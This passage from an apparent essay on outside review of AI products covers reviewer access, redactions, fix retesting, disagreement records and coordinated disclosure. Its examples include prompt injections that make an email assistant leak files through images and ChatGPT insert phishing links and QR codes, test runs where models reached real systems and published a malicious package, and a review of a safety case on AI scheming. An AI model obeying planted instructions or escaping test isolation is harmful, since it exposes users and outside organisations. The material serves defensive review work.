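The restrictions on talking to staff are harder to work around. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that employees are the people who show outsiders what they're missing, and that no assessor can read the company's internal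 Slack messages. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such reviews exist yet.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. A rule like this protects a vendor from hearsay, since employees can be mistaken. But suppose an engineer tells the email assistant's reviewer that someone switched the filter off for two weeks in February, and no log survives. If the vendor declines to confirm this, the reviewer can report only that it declined, and customers don't learn when the filter may have been off. The vendor should have to answer such a question with "true", "false" or "we don't know", and the reviewer should be able to publish the answer.

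Other restrictions do little damage. Keeping secret material on the vendor's own machines slows the work, but it doesn't change what a reviewer may conclude or publish. The Straits Times reports that the METR and Redwood researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Attackers also have reason to target reviewers with deep access. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

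### How to redact a report

Vendors have good reasons to remove some things from a public report, such as a working attack on an unrepaired product. But a source told Reuters that information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which has led to disputes. The reviewer should at least be able to say where the vendor removed something, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it.

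METR has tried several ways of telling readers about redactions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI developers, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's Lucas Sato went further when a reader asked about the organisation's earlier report on GPT-5. He listed the redacted material, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, and repeated that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. The list is more useful than the statement alone because readers can judge whether the missing items sound important.

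A reviewer can also judge a vendor's redactions. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted version and assessed the redactions, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. This works well when a vendor writes its own risk report, but it can't reveal evidence that the vendor left out of both versions.

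The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of Transluce's terms because nobody outside the company can check those models, while customers can test released ones themselves. The complete report still goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disagreements over access and redactions. The committee can press for fixes, but the public can't see whether it does.

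### AEF-1 and the White House accord

Because these terms vary so much, readers need a way to compare them. Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. If other assessors reported against the same standard, a reader could compare the conditions of Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI with those of METR's work at Anthropic without having to work them out from two announcements. But reviewers can document every condition under AEF-1 and still have too little access to support their conclusion.

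Other companies may soon have to negotiate such terms. Anthropic, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, says signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its embedded assessments also support its commitments under the accord.

A pledge to use an outside auditor doesn't specify how much the auditor may see. A company could meet such a pledge by hiring an auditor who reads only the documents the company selects.

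### "Vendor reports fixed" and "reviewer confirmed fixed"

After the summer pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Both organisations said they had not verified the fixes. The review should record those findings as "vendor reports fixed", with the date and exact wording of OpenAI's statement, because "production safeguards" may not cover everything in the 61 pages.

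Vendors know their own systems best, and many of their fixes work, but the engineer who wrote a fix tends to test the failure they had in mind and may have the same blind spot that caused it. "Reviewer confirmed fixed" should mean that someone outside the vendor tried to make the deployed product fail again and couldn't. The entry should include the tests, the version and the dates.

The original reviewer is usually the best person to retest, because they know the failing case and what they tried before it. Short engagements make this difficult. If Transluce reports a problem in its sixth week, OpenAI may not fix it until after the team has left. A contract should reserve a few days of access for retesting after the main work ends. An unpaid outsider who reported a bug has no obligation to retest it, but a good failing case lets another outsider do so. If nobody retests the fix, the entry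 stays at "vendor reports fixed".

### A retest of the email assistant

On 7 April the vendor writes that it has fixed the image leak, and that the app now loads links and images only from approved sites. The reviewer retests over the next three days, with these invented results:

| Test | What the reviewer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original failing case | Sends the email that leaked a file through an image in 4 of 50 runs, word for word and with the same settings | 0 of 100 runs leak |
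| The fix itself | Openly asks for an image from the reviewer's server, which worked 20 times out of 20 before | 0 of 20 requests arrive |
| First unseen variant | Rewrites the email and asks for the string backwards | 0 of 50 runs leak |
| Second unseen variant | Puts the instruction in a stranger's document, saved among the company's files, and asks a question about the document | 5 of 50 runs leak |
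| Ordinary use | Makes 30 everyday requests, such as summarising a newsletter with pictures | 29 succeed, compared with 30 before the fix |

The reviewer reruns the original case first because it is the only one with a known failure rate, and that rate determines how many clean runs the reviewer needs. This test is weak on its own because the vendor has had the email for two weeks and could have passed by blocking one of its sentences.

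The unseen variants show whether the vendor fixed the underlying weakness or only the reported example. The reviewer should write them for the retest instead of saving working attacks from the first round, because customers remain exposed to any attack that the vendor doesn't know about. Each variant should change one thing that an attacker could easily change, such as the wording, the file type or the location of the instruction. Once the reviewer reports a variant, it becomes a known case, and the next retest needs new variants.

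In this example, the second variant shows that the vendor applied the list of approved sites to email summaries but not to answers about files. A reviewer with access to the code might have found this in minutes by checking which screens use the list. The reviewer had only a trial account, and so had to guess that the two screens might differ.

A fix that breaks ordinary use can end up weakening security, but reviewers often skip testing for this because a broken feature isn't itself a security failure. If the fix strips the pictures from every newsletter, customers will complain, and an administrator may add so many sites to the approved list that it no longer protects anyone. The vendor could also have stopped the leak by switching off web access for everybody. That would be a legitimate emergency measure, but the report should describe it as withdrawing a feature, since the leak may return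 when web access is restored.

The reviewer ran all these tests on the deployed product, using one account opened before the fix and one opened after it. Vendors often release changes to some customers first, so a fix can work on a new account and be missing from an old one. A demonstration on the vendor's test server would show only that the vendor has written a fix. Timing also matters in larger reviews. OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, and their findings may not hold for the released version. Rein and Kaufman did not evaluate changes that OpenAI was already making to its monitoring during their visit.

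The entry for the email assistant would now read:

> The vendor reported the problem fixed on 7 April 2026. The reviewer confirmed the fix for images in email summaries, where 0 of 100 runs leaked in tests on 8–10 April. The app build was shown on the settings page, but the server version was not shown. The problem was not fixed for images in answers about files, where 5 of 50 runs leaked (10%, interval 4% to 21%).

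The vendor shouldn't tell customers that the leak is closed, because a stranger can still get company files if a worker saves the stranger's document.

### When the reviewer's own test is faulty

Reviewers make mistakes too, and one faulty test environment can affect several clients. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a problem in an evaluation run with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. The model was told it had no internet access, but the supposedly isolated environment was connected. The target's invented name also happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real site. According to a commentary in SC Media, Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same issue in one test scenario. It fixed the problem and notified the affected parties.

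Anthropic checked more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs that summer and found three cases in which models working in third-party environments had reached real systems. In one, a model published a malicious software package to a public registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

The harm to outsiders is the most urgent problem, but such a fault also undermines the results. If a model could look up answers online, its score doesn't show what it can do in isolation. Clients may already have used that score to decide which safeguards to build.

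The SC Media commentary proposes that contracts deal with this in advance. The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, including:

- the version of the test environment and the network access it really had
- the list of targets
- the model and its safeguards as configured
- whether other clients shared the environment
- an identifier for the stored evidence.

If the evaluator later found a serious defect in an environment used for a client's runs, it would have to tell that client, even if the defect was found during someone else's test. The client could also ask which of its past runs the defect affected, and the evaluator could answer without revealing anything about its other clients.

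Vendors should adopt this proposal. Keeping the record takes little effort while the tests are running, but reconstructing it months later may be impossible if the logs have expired. The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on the evaluator to discover and admit the defect. A vendor can rely less on the evaluator by rerunning a small sample of the tests in its own environment and comparing the results.

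The same duty applies to a reviewer working alone. Suppose the email assistant's reviewer learns in May that their server was refusing connections during 40 of the 100 clean runs. Those 40 runs don't count, because no string could have reached the server whatever the assistant did. The result becomes 0 of 60, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3% to 5%. The reviewer should send a correction to the vendor and to anyone else whose product they tested against that server during the outage. They could have caught the fault at the time by opening an address on the server from an ordinary browser before and after each batch of runs.

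## How should unresolved disagreements be recorded?

After the April retest, the email assistant's vendor and reviewer agree that a stranger's document can still make the assistant leak a company file, but the vendor rates the leak's severity Low and the reviewer rates it High. If neither side changes its mind, they should write a disagreement record, which states each side's position and evidence and what would settle the matter. Without one, customers hear only from the side they ask, and the next engineer to open the case has to start the argument again.

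### What is the disagreement about?

Two sides can argue for weeks without noticing that they are arguing about different things. The vendor first rated the leak as low severity, saying that the test account held nothing of value. It might have meant that the reviewer hadn't shown the attack could reach valuable files, which a test could settle, or that a leak matters only if somebody loses something, which is an opinion about how to rate leaks.

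Most disagreements over a finding concern one of five questions:

| Question | Evidence that can settle it | Example from the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Did the failure occur? | Logs, marked strings and repeated runs on the same version | The vendor suspects that the reviewer's own browser opened the address |
| Does it break a promise? | The exact wording that customers saw, with its date | The vendor says that "sends data" doesn't cover loading an image |
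| How severe is it? | Tests of what the attack can reach, and the definitions in the rating scale | The two sides disagree about which files a stranger could get |
| Does a control work? | Tests of the deployed control, including attempts to get round it | The vendor says that its filter stops the leak |
| Is the fix sufficient? | A retest with variants that the vendor hasn't seen | The list of approved sites covers email summaries but not answers about files |

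Arguments over whether a behaviour is a vulnerability at all usually turn on the promise.

Auditors of US government programmes break findings down in a similar way. For performance audits, which assess how well a programme works, the Government Accountability Office's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) lists four elements of a finding that auditors should develop where relevant: the criteria, or what should happen; the condition, or what does happen; the cause of the difference; and its effect. When a vendor flatly rejects a finding, the reviewer can ask which of the four it disputes. A vendor that disputes only the effect has conceded that the string leaked, and the reviewer should record that concession.

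GAO also tells auditors that evidence they observe directly is generally more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and that evidence from a knowledgeable, unbiased third party is generally more reliable than evidence from the audited body's managers. On that ranking, the log from the reviewer's server outweighs an engineer's recollection that the filter was on. However, a reviewer who hopes for a bounty also has an interest in the outcome.

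Some disagreements remain after all the testing is done. Suppose both sides accept that the hostile document works in 10% of runs and could reach any shared file. The vendor may still want to leave images on during the two weeks a fix takes, because customers use them every day, while the reviewer thinks displaying images is never worth the risk of leaking a company file. They now differ only in how much risk they will accept for convenience. The record should include this difference and name who has the right to decide. The vendor decides what it ships, but customers can decide about their own files only if the vendor tells them about the leak.

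Reviewers can quickly spot a dispute that tests won't settle by asking each side, before any testing, what result would change its mind. A side that can't name one is probably arguing about values or the meaning of a word.

### What auditors do when the audited body objects

GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials* requires auditors to report what the audited body's officials think of the findings, conclusions and recommendations, along with any corrections they plan. If the officials reply in writing, the auditors include a copy or summary of the reply. If they reply only in conversation, the auditors write a summary and send it to the officials to check.

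The auditors then have to judge the reply. If it conflicts with the draft and they find it valid and well supported, they change the report. If they disagree with it, they explain why in the report. If the body refuses to comment, or can't do so within a reasonable time, they may publish the report without its comments and say that it gave none.

GAO separates these replies from "technical comments", which correct facts or wording. Suppose the email vendor replies that the reviewer gave the wrong app build and that the outgoing filter blocks the attack. The reviewer can correct the build number but needs to test the claim about the filter, and should print that claim beside the result in the report.

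Under these rules the auditor has the last word. This is reasonable for government auditors, who must meet standards for qualifications and quality control, but a stranger testing an AI system with a trial account has met no such standards. In a security review, the vendor should therefore write its own entry in the record, and each side should get one reply to the other.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar procedure for audits of AI companies. At set points, the company can correct factual errors, supply context or evidence that the auditors missed, and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditors document its responses and include them in the final record "where appropriate", so that readers can see the objections and how the auditors dealt with them. GAO's rule on including responses is better because it doesn't let the auditor leave out a substantive objection.

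The AI proposal adds an escalation process, such as arbitration, for disagreements that the ordinary review doesn't resolve. This process should not significantly delay the audit. The passage on disputes doesn't name an arbitrator or set a deadline, so a contract would have to do both. The two sides should choose the arbitrator before there are any findings to dispute. If the vendor alone chooses and pays the arbitrator, the arbitrator will have much the same conflict of interest that Brundage and colleagues want to remove from auditing.

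Arbitration works best for disputes about what words mean. An arbitrator with the contract and the vendor's security page could rule in a few days on whether "never sends data to outside addresses" covers loading an image. For a dispute about whether a filter works, a day of testing would give a better answer than arbitration. An arbitrator can say whom the contract allows to decide how much risk is acceptable, but has no better claim to make that decision than the customers whose files are at stake.

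AI findings also need an arbitrator who understands failure rates. Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel for disputes over AI flaws, and they point out that everyone expects machine-learning systems to make some mistakes. A vendor can therefore reject a valid report by saying the system is operating within its normal limits, and outsiders can't check the statistics behind that claim. A panel could refuse to consider such a reply until the vendor supplied its number of runs and failures.

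### The CVE catalogue's "disputed" tag

The CVE programme can keep a catalogue entry public while people disagree about it. Someone who thinks an entry is wrong sends their reasons to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that issued its number. Under the programme's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* as it stood before July 2025, the CNA checked that the reasons were clear and complete, decided whether the dispute was valid, and could update the entry. Anyone unhappy with the outcome could appeal to the bodies that supervise CNAs, each of which followed the same steps. If the dispute was valid but the CNA would not change the entry, a CNA of last resort tagged it DISPUTED.

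A second version of the policy has applied since 2 July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. VulDB, a vulnerability database that also issues CVE numbers, marks a disputed entry both on its website and in the data that other programs read. It also publishes the objector's reasons, which it says the policy requires it to quote or paraphrase.

An earlier CVE Program rule, *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, acknowledged that one person may consider something a vulnerability while another considers it intended functionality. It marked disputed entries with "DISPUTED" at the start of the description and a short note at the end explaining the dispute.

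A dispute does not by itself discredit an entry. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 126 CVE entries from 2023 that were still tagged as disputed, about 0.4% of that year's 31,103, and 17 that the programme had rejected after a dispute. For 2024, it counted 105 still tagged and 82 rejected. In both years, more disputed entries kept the tag than were rejected, but the counts don't show how many disputes ended with the entry upheld and the tag removed.

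Some disputes are resolved. The CVE Board, the programme's governing body, discussed a case in which a vendor that issues its own CVE numbers disagreed with another CNA, acting for a researcher, about whether a vulnerability existed. MITRE set up a shared thread for the two, and the CNA that had raised the dispute eventually published an entry. MITRE says disputes arise more often after publication than before it, for example because the vendor had no security process or because communication failed. Sending the vendor a draft should therefore prevent some disputes.

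For AI reviews, the best features of CVE's "disputed" tag are that people and software can both see it, the entry stays public, and the objector's reasons appear with it. Its main weakness is that it can stay on an entry indefinitely, as board members explain in We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags*. Readers also can't tell from the word "disputed" whether the two sides disagree about a log file or about a definition.

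Written rules reduce such disputes but can't prevent them. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, warn that decisions about insecure default settings may attract more disputes than others. They also advise CNAs not to treat a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The email vendor could cite this advice against a reviewer who got a string past the filter by writing it backwards. The advice would be a weak defence for the images, because the reviewer could call the filter's failure to check them a specific flaw in the implementation.

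### Twenty objections to a safety case

A vendor's argument that its system is safe can contain dozens of claims, whereas a security finding usually contains one. Barrett and colleagues (2026) recorded their disagreements with one such argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's 2025 case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and cited tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the capabilities it would need.

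Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers recorded their objections as "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. Each has a number that identifies its target. D1.1-2, for example, is the second objection to claim C1.1. The objection is that a model with situational awareness but no stealth could still cause severe harm, perhaps by persuading staff to reduce oversight. Some defeaters come with a suggested repair, such as narrowing the claim. The reviewers listed 20 defeaters and marked the ten that DeepMind had already raised.

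The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case combines several objections into an argument that the conclusion doesn't follow, without trying to show that harm will occur:

- The tests can't establish that the model lacks the dangerous abilities. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness, for instance, check whether the model realises that it must change a configuration file.
- DeepMind hasn't shown that the oversight it applies to human staff would be enough for AI systems, which work faster and produce more than people can review.
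- Tests of a product can't justify deploying it without evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls changes to the model.

For the email assistant, a defeater might be "the tests used only one marked file". A counter-case might be that the vendor closes each path only after somebody reports it, so tests that find no problems in today's paths can't support the word "never".

This format allows for partial agreement. The reviewers thought the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. The two sides may therefore disagree little about the test results and much more about what they imply for real use.

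### What is lost without the developer's answers

The list doesn't include DeepMind's answers to the individual objections, though some answers might have taken only a sentence. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it deployed the model or had published it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind had called it research, their complaints about missing engineering documents would have mattered much less, but their objection that the main claim was too broad would still have applied. They also didn't know whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

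The missing answers also delayed Barrett and colleagues, who had to work out for themselves what the system consisted of and how it might cause harm. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before going further.

No one tested the reviewers' own arguments in public either. To rebut the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, they cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release. But they define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so this loss doesn't qualify. Their other main example is a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It does qualify, since it cost $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

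DeepMind could have replied that CrowdStrike's error was an accident, while DeepMind's argument was about deliberate, covert sabotage. The reviewers could have answered that the main claim, as worded, covers any severe harm, and that they understood the broad wording to be intentional. This exchange would have shown whether the two sides disagreed about how well oversight works or only about how the claim was worded.

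Disagreement over what counts as severe harm is a dispute about values. DeepMind researchers had written in another paper that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees, the developer has to say what scale of harm its safety case covers. They based their own threshold on two public ones. They report that New York's RAISE Act counts more than 50 deaths or severe injuries as catastrophic, while a British government scale starts its severe category at 101 deaths. An accident that killed 70 people would meet the first threshold but not the second, and no experiment could show which is right. A record can only state each side's threshold next to its conclusion, so that readers can apply their own.

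Barrett and colleagues say the closest work to theirs is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from October 2025 and March 2026. A review of a whole risk report needs an overall verdict as well as a list of objections. Brundage and colleagues suggest stating the verdict plainly, for example that the auditor agrees with the company that the risk is currently low, and then giving any reservations. The reviewer should give separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the main reasons for it. For example, the email assistant's reviewer might agree that links no longer leak files but doubt the vendor's explanation that the filter recognises company data, because nobody has tested it with disguised data.

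### A disagreement record for the email assistant

The two ratings of the remaining leak come from different answers to two of the eight CVSS questions. The reviewer says that the attack takes little effort and that the loss of confidentiality is high, which gives a score of 7.4. The vendor says that the attack takes a lot of effort, because 45 of the 50 runs failed, and that the loss is low, because the only file to leak came from the worker's own folder. Those answers give 3.4. The other two combinations fall in between:

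| | High loss of confidentiality | Low loss of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 7.4, High (reviewer) | 4.7, Medium |
| High effort | 6.1, Medium | 3.4, Low (vendor) |

A test can show which files the attack reaches, and once both sides know that, their ratings will be only one label apart. More runs won't settle their disagreement about effort, because they already accept that the attack succeeded in 5 of 50 runs. They differ only over how CVSS should treat an attack that usually fails.

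The record could read as follows, again with invented details:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in dispute, in words both accept | "The leak through images in answers about files is of High severity under CVSS version 3.1." |
| Agreed facts | In tests on 8–10 April 2026, a stranger's document made the assistant send a marked string to an outside server in 5 of 50 runs. Web access was on (the default is off). |
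| Reviewer's position and evidence | High (7.4). An attacker can send many documents at almost no cost. The document told the assistant which file to send and could have named another; not tested. |
| Vendor's position and evidence | Low (3.4). Nine attempts in ten fail. The vendor states that the assistant can't open other folders when it answers questions about files; no evidence supplied. |
| Type of dispute | Severity. Which files the attack reaches is a question of fact. What counts as high effort is a question of interpretation. |
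| Test that would settle it | Put marked files in three other shared folders and run the attack 75 times on each. If any string arrives, the vendor accepts "high" for confidentiality. If none does, the reviewer accepts "low". No test would settle the question about effort, so both scores stay in the record. |
| Who carries the risk meanwhile | Customers with web access on. The vendor's head of product accepted this on 14 April and will tell those customers by 17 April how to turn it off. |
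| Review date | 28 April 2026, or sooner if the vendor changes how the app loads images |

The disputed claim should be stated in neutral wording that both sides accept, because each side will otherwise describe the dispute in a way that favours it. A vendor might write "theoretical risk in a non-default setting", and a reviewer might write "company files exposed to strangers". Accepting the wording doesn't mean agreeing that the claim is true. Each side then writes its own position, and the other can correct facts in it but not edit the argument.

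The number of runs is based on the retest, which gave a 95% interval of 4% to 21% for the failure rate. Even if the true rate is 4%, the chance of seeing no leak in 75 runs is only about 5%. The two sides should agree on what each result will mean before anyone runs the test, so that neither can reinterpret the outcome. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators conducting audits register their questions, measures and success criteria in advance.

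The entry on risk has to identify who could be harmed and who decided to leave them exposed. Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind for listing doubts about its own safety case without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable. A vendor makes the same mistake when it writes "risk accepted" without recording who accepted the risk or why.

The record should set a consequence for missing the review date, so that neither side can gain by putting off the folder test. If the vendor has agreed to run the test and hasn't done so by 28 April, the record should show the test as overdue and use the reviewer's answer on confidentiality until the vendor runs it. If the reviewer has agreed to run it and misses the date, the vendor's answer should apply until the reviewer does.

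When the test is done, its result should be added to the record alongside the original positions. Anyone who received a version that proved wrong should be told of the error. Similarly, GAO requires auditors who discover that their evidence for a published audit was insufficient to take the report off their website, post a notice there and tell the report's known users.

### Delay, lawsuits and weak objections

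Recording disagreements needn't delay repairs, even if a vendor disputes every finding, because a repair doesn't depend on an agreed rating. The email vendor accepts that files leak, so its engineers can extend the list of approved sites while the argument about severity continues. The folder test is also quick. At three minutes a run, 225 runs take a little over 11 hours, or just over an hour if split across ten accounts. If a vendor doesn't reply at all, it works well to follow GAO's rule, under which the reviewer sets a reasonable deadline, then issues the report and states that no comments arrived.

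A full record of a disagreement takes time to write, and most findings don't need one. If the two sides' severity scores differ by half a point on a fault that the vendor will fix this week, a sentence in the report is enough. A full record is worth writing when the disagreement would change what somebody does, such as whether the vendor warns its customers.

A vendor's lawyers may object that the record would help anyone who sues, because it would show that the vendor knew about the leak, when it knew, and who decided to wait. This risk is real but smaller than it seems, since the reviewer's report and the vendor's emails already show most of this. The record could also help the vendor by showing that it investigated promptly and had reasons for its decision. Whether it helps or hurts the vendor overall will depend on the contract and the country. The greater danger for the review may be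 that nervous staff write replies too vague to test.

GAO's rules suggest a compromise. Auditors who find a likely breach of law or contract may ask lawyers whether publishing it would harm legal proceedings, and may leave out of the public report anything that would. They can also put sensitive details, such as those about computer security, in a separate report for the people who have to act on them. But they must say in the public report that they have left something out and why, and must consider whether the omission distorts the results. For the email assistant, the public record could give both ratings and the reasons for them, and a restricted version could include the hostile document and the folder names. The legal objection is therefore a poor reason to keep no record, because reviewers can meet it by limiting who sees some of the details.

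The most serious objection is that a record can make a weak argument look as strong as a well-supported one, as when a table puts a bare assertion beside 50 documented runs. GAO avoids this by requiring auditors to assess the audited body's comments as well as print them. VulDB asks anyone who disputes an entry for proof and a short statement. A disagreement record should include the evidence for each position, or the words "no evidence supplied" where there is none. An objection with neither evidence nor a proposed test should get one line and shouldn't delay anything.

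Reviewers can also bury a strong objection among weak ones. The list of 20 defeaters isn't ranked, so the complaint that DeepMind's human comparison data were sparse and noisy has the same prominence as the complaint that its main claim went beyond its evidence. The counter-cases partly make up for this by focusing on the most important parts of the argument. In a shorter record, each side can mark which of its points would change the conclusion if correct. For the email assistant, the vendor would mark its statement about folders, and a reader would quickly see that the vendor hasn't yet supported it.

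## When should a disputed finding be passed on or published?

If a vendor rejects a finding without naming any evidence that would change its decision, or stops answering for about two weeks, the reviewer should take the finding to someone else. The reviewer can usually wait to publish until the deadline set in the first report, but should publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or if users can protect themselves only by knowing about it.

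### The 90-day limit

In coordinated disclosure, the reviewer tells the vendor first and publishes later. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* describes this as a way to reduce attackers' advantage while the vendor deals with the flaw. Announcing a flaw users can't do anything about may help attackers more than users. But silence leaves users exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. CERT/CC doubts that any formula can minimise the harm.

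The usual compromise is to publish 90 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made this limit popular. Under its 2021 policy, if the vendor releases a fix in time, the team gives users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details. According to *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the agency may publish 45 days after first trying to reach a vendor that doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, even if there is no patch.

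Partial fixes make it unclear when the 90 days begin. The email assistant's reviewer reported the image leak on 24 March, so the limit would fall on 22 June. On 10 April the reviewer reported that images still leaked in answers about files. If that report started a new period, the vendor would have until 9 July, and each incomplete fix would give it more time. The 22 June limit should stand, because the weakness is the same one in another part of the app. A leak with a different cause should get its own 90 days.

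### Appeal, coordinator, other vendors or the public

**Appealing inside the vendor** is quick and keeps the details private. It works best when the reviewer has new evidence, as Aonan Guan did when GitHub reopened a report it had closed. But the same team may reread the same argument while the flaw stays open, so the appeal should go to a different person and ask for a decision by a stated date.

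A vendor's silence may only mean that the report got lost. In July 2026, five agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), the guidance advises vendors to acknowledge reports within two or three business days and to keep them out of customer support channels, where staff may overlook them.

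CISA had just made that mistake itself. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository and got no answer to nine notification emails. CISA learned of the problem on 15 May, when a reporter asked about it. It later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". Going to a reporter was reasonable because anyone could have found the keys, and each day of waiting added to the risk.

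A coordinator can mediate, reach people the reviewer can't and protect a reviewer who wants to stay anonymous. CERT/CC considers taking a case when a vendor has been silent for about two weeks, several vendors are affected or the two sides would benefit from a mediator. It promises a first response within three days but may decline the case. If it accepts, more people will see the details, and anyone who joins the case later in its VINCE system can read the whole earlier discussion. A reviewer should therefore describe the flaw in VINCE but withhold the working attack until somebody needs it to reproduce the failure.

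**Telling other affected vendors** protects their customers and may show that a fix is possible. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company LayerX found in six AI browser products. By LayerX's account, one vendor fixed it, another's patch failed, a third closed the report and three never answered. If LayerX had told only the vendor that closed the report, users of the other five products would have had to rely on someone else finding the flaw. But each new recipient could leak the flaw, and the reviewer has to test each product separately. The reviewer should give every vendor the same publication date, since an early announcement by one exposes the others.

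**Publishing** lets customers protect themselves and other researchers check the claim. It may also be the only remaining way to press a vendor for a fix. In *The Summer of Johann* (August 2025), Willison noted that vendors had left unfixed many of the AI flaws reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger. The drawbacks are that attackers read the same post, the reviewer may be wrong, and the bounty terms or contract may forbid publication. The July guidance advises vendors against blanket non-disclosure agreements, and a reviewer should refuse one that has no end date.

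### ChatGPhish: published after 30 days

Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes an attack on ChatGPT's summaries of web pages. The attacker puts text on a page, such as a GitHub project description, instructing the model to add an account notice after its summary. When a Firefox user asked for a summary, ChatGPT gave a genuine one, then warned of a new device on the user's account and offered a link to the attacker's site.

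In a second version, the answer displayed a QR code. A victim who scanned it would open the attacker's page on a phone, out of reach of the security tools on their computer. ChatGPT also loaded images from the attacker's server automatically, which gave the attacker the reader's IP address and browser type, and the time of the answer. Permiso repeated the attack from a page on its own site to rule out a fault specific to GitHub.

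Permiso, an identity security company, gives these dates for 2026:

- 29 April: It reports the problem to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for companies.
- 30 April: OpenAI marks the report "Not Reproducible", citing too little detail.
- 1 May: Permiso sends a new report with fuller steps, screenshots and clearer demonstrations. OpenAI marks it "Not Applicable", then changes this to a duplicate of an earlier report.
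- 7 May: A further exchange concerns the wider impact, including phishing and QR codes. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) describes this as a request from Permiso.
- 29 May: Permiso publishes.

Permiso lists no reply from OpenAI after 1 May. Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment but printed no response, so only Permiso's account is public.

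OpenAI's first answer was probably fair, since Permiso responded by adding the missing steps. The second report also had a more modest title. The first report's title had claimed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in the victim's browser, but the published post doesn't demonstrate that.

The later labels are harder to interpret. "Not Applicable" suggests that OpenAI didn't regard the behaviour as a problem for its bounty programme. "Duplicate" means that somebody had already reported it, but OpenAI might have accepted, declined or not read that earlier report. A vendor that closes a report as a duplicate should say when the earlier one was sent, whether it is still open and when it expects a fix, all of which it can do without revealing who sent it.

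Permiso had some good reasons to publish. At least one other person knew of the problem, OpenAI had given no date for a fix, and users could protect themselves by distrusting links and QR codes in summaries. Permiso had also published a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot in March, so the general method was already public.

Still, 30 days is a third of the usual limit, and Permiso's timeline doesn't mention giving OpenAI a deadline or contacting a coordinator. By 21 May, two weeks after the last exchange, the case would have met CERT/CC's usual test for vendor silence. Permiso also believed that other browser summarisers could have the same weakness, which is another of CERT/CC's reasons to step in. Asking a coordinator before publishing would have been better. But publishing early probably did little extra harm, because the hostile instruction is a few lines of plain English that a competent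 attacker could write unaided.

### Is it worth reporting every prompt that works?

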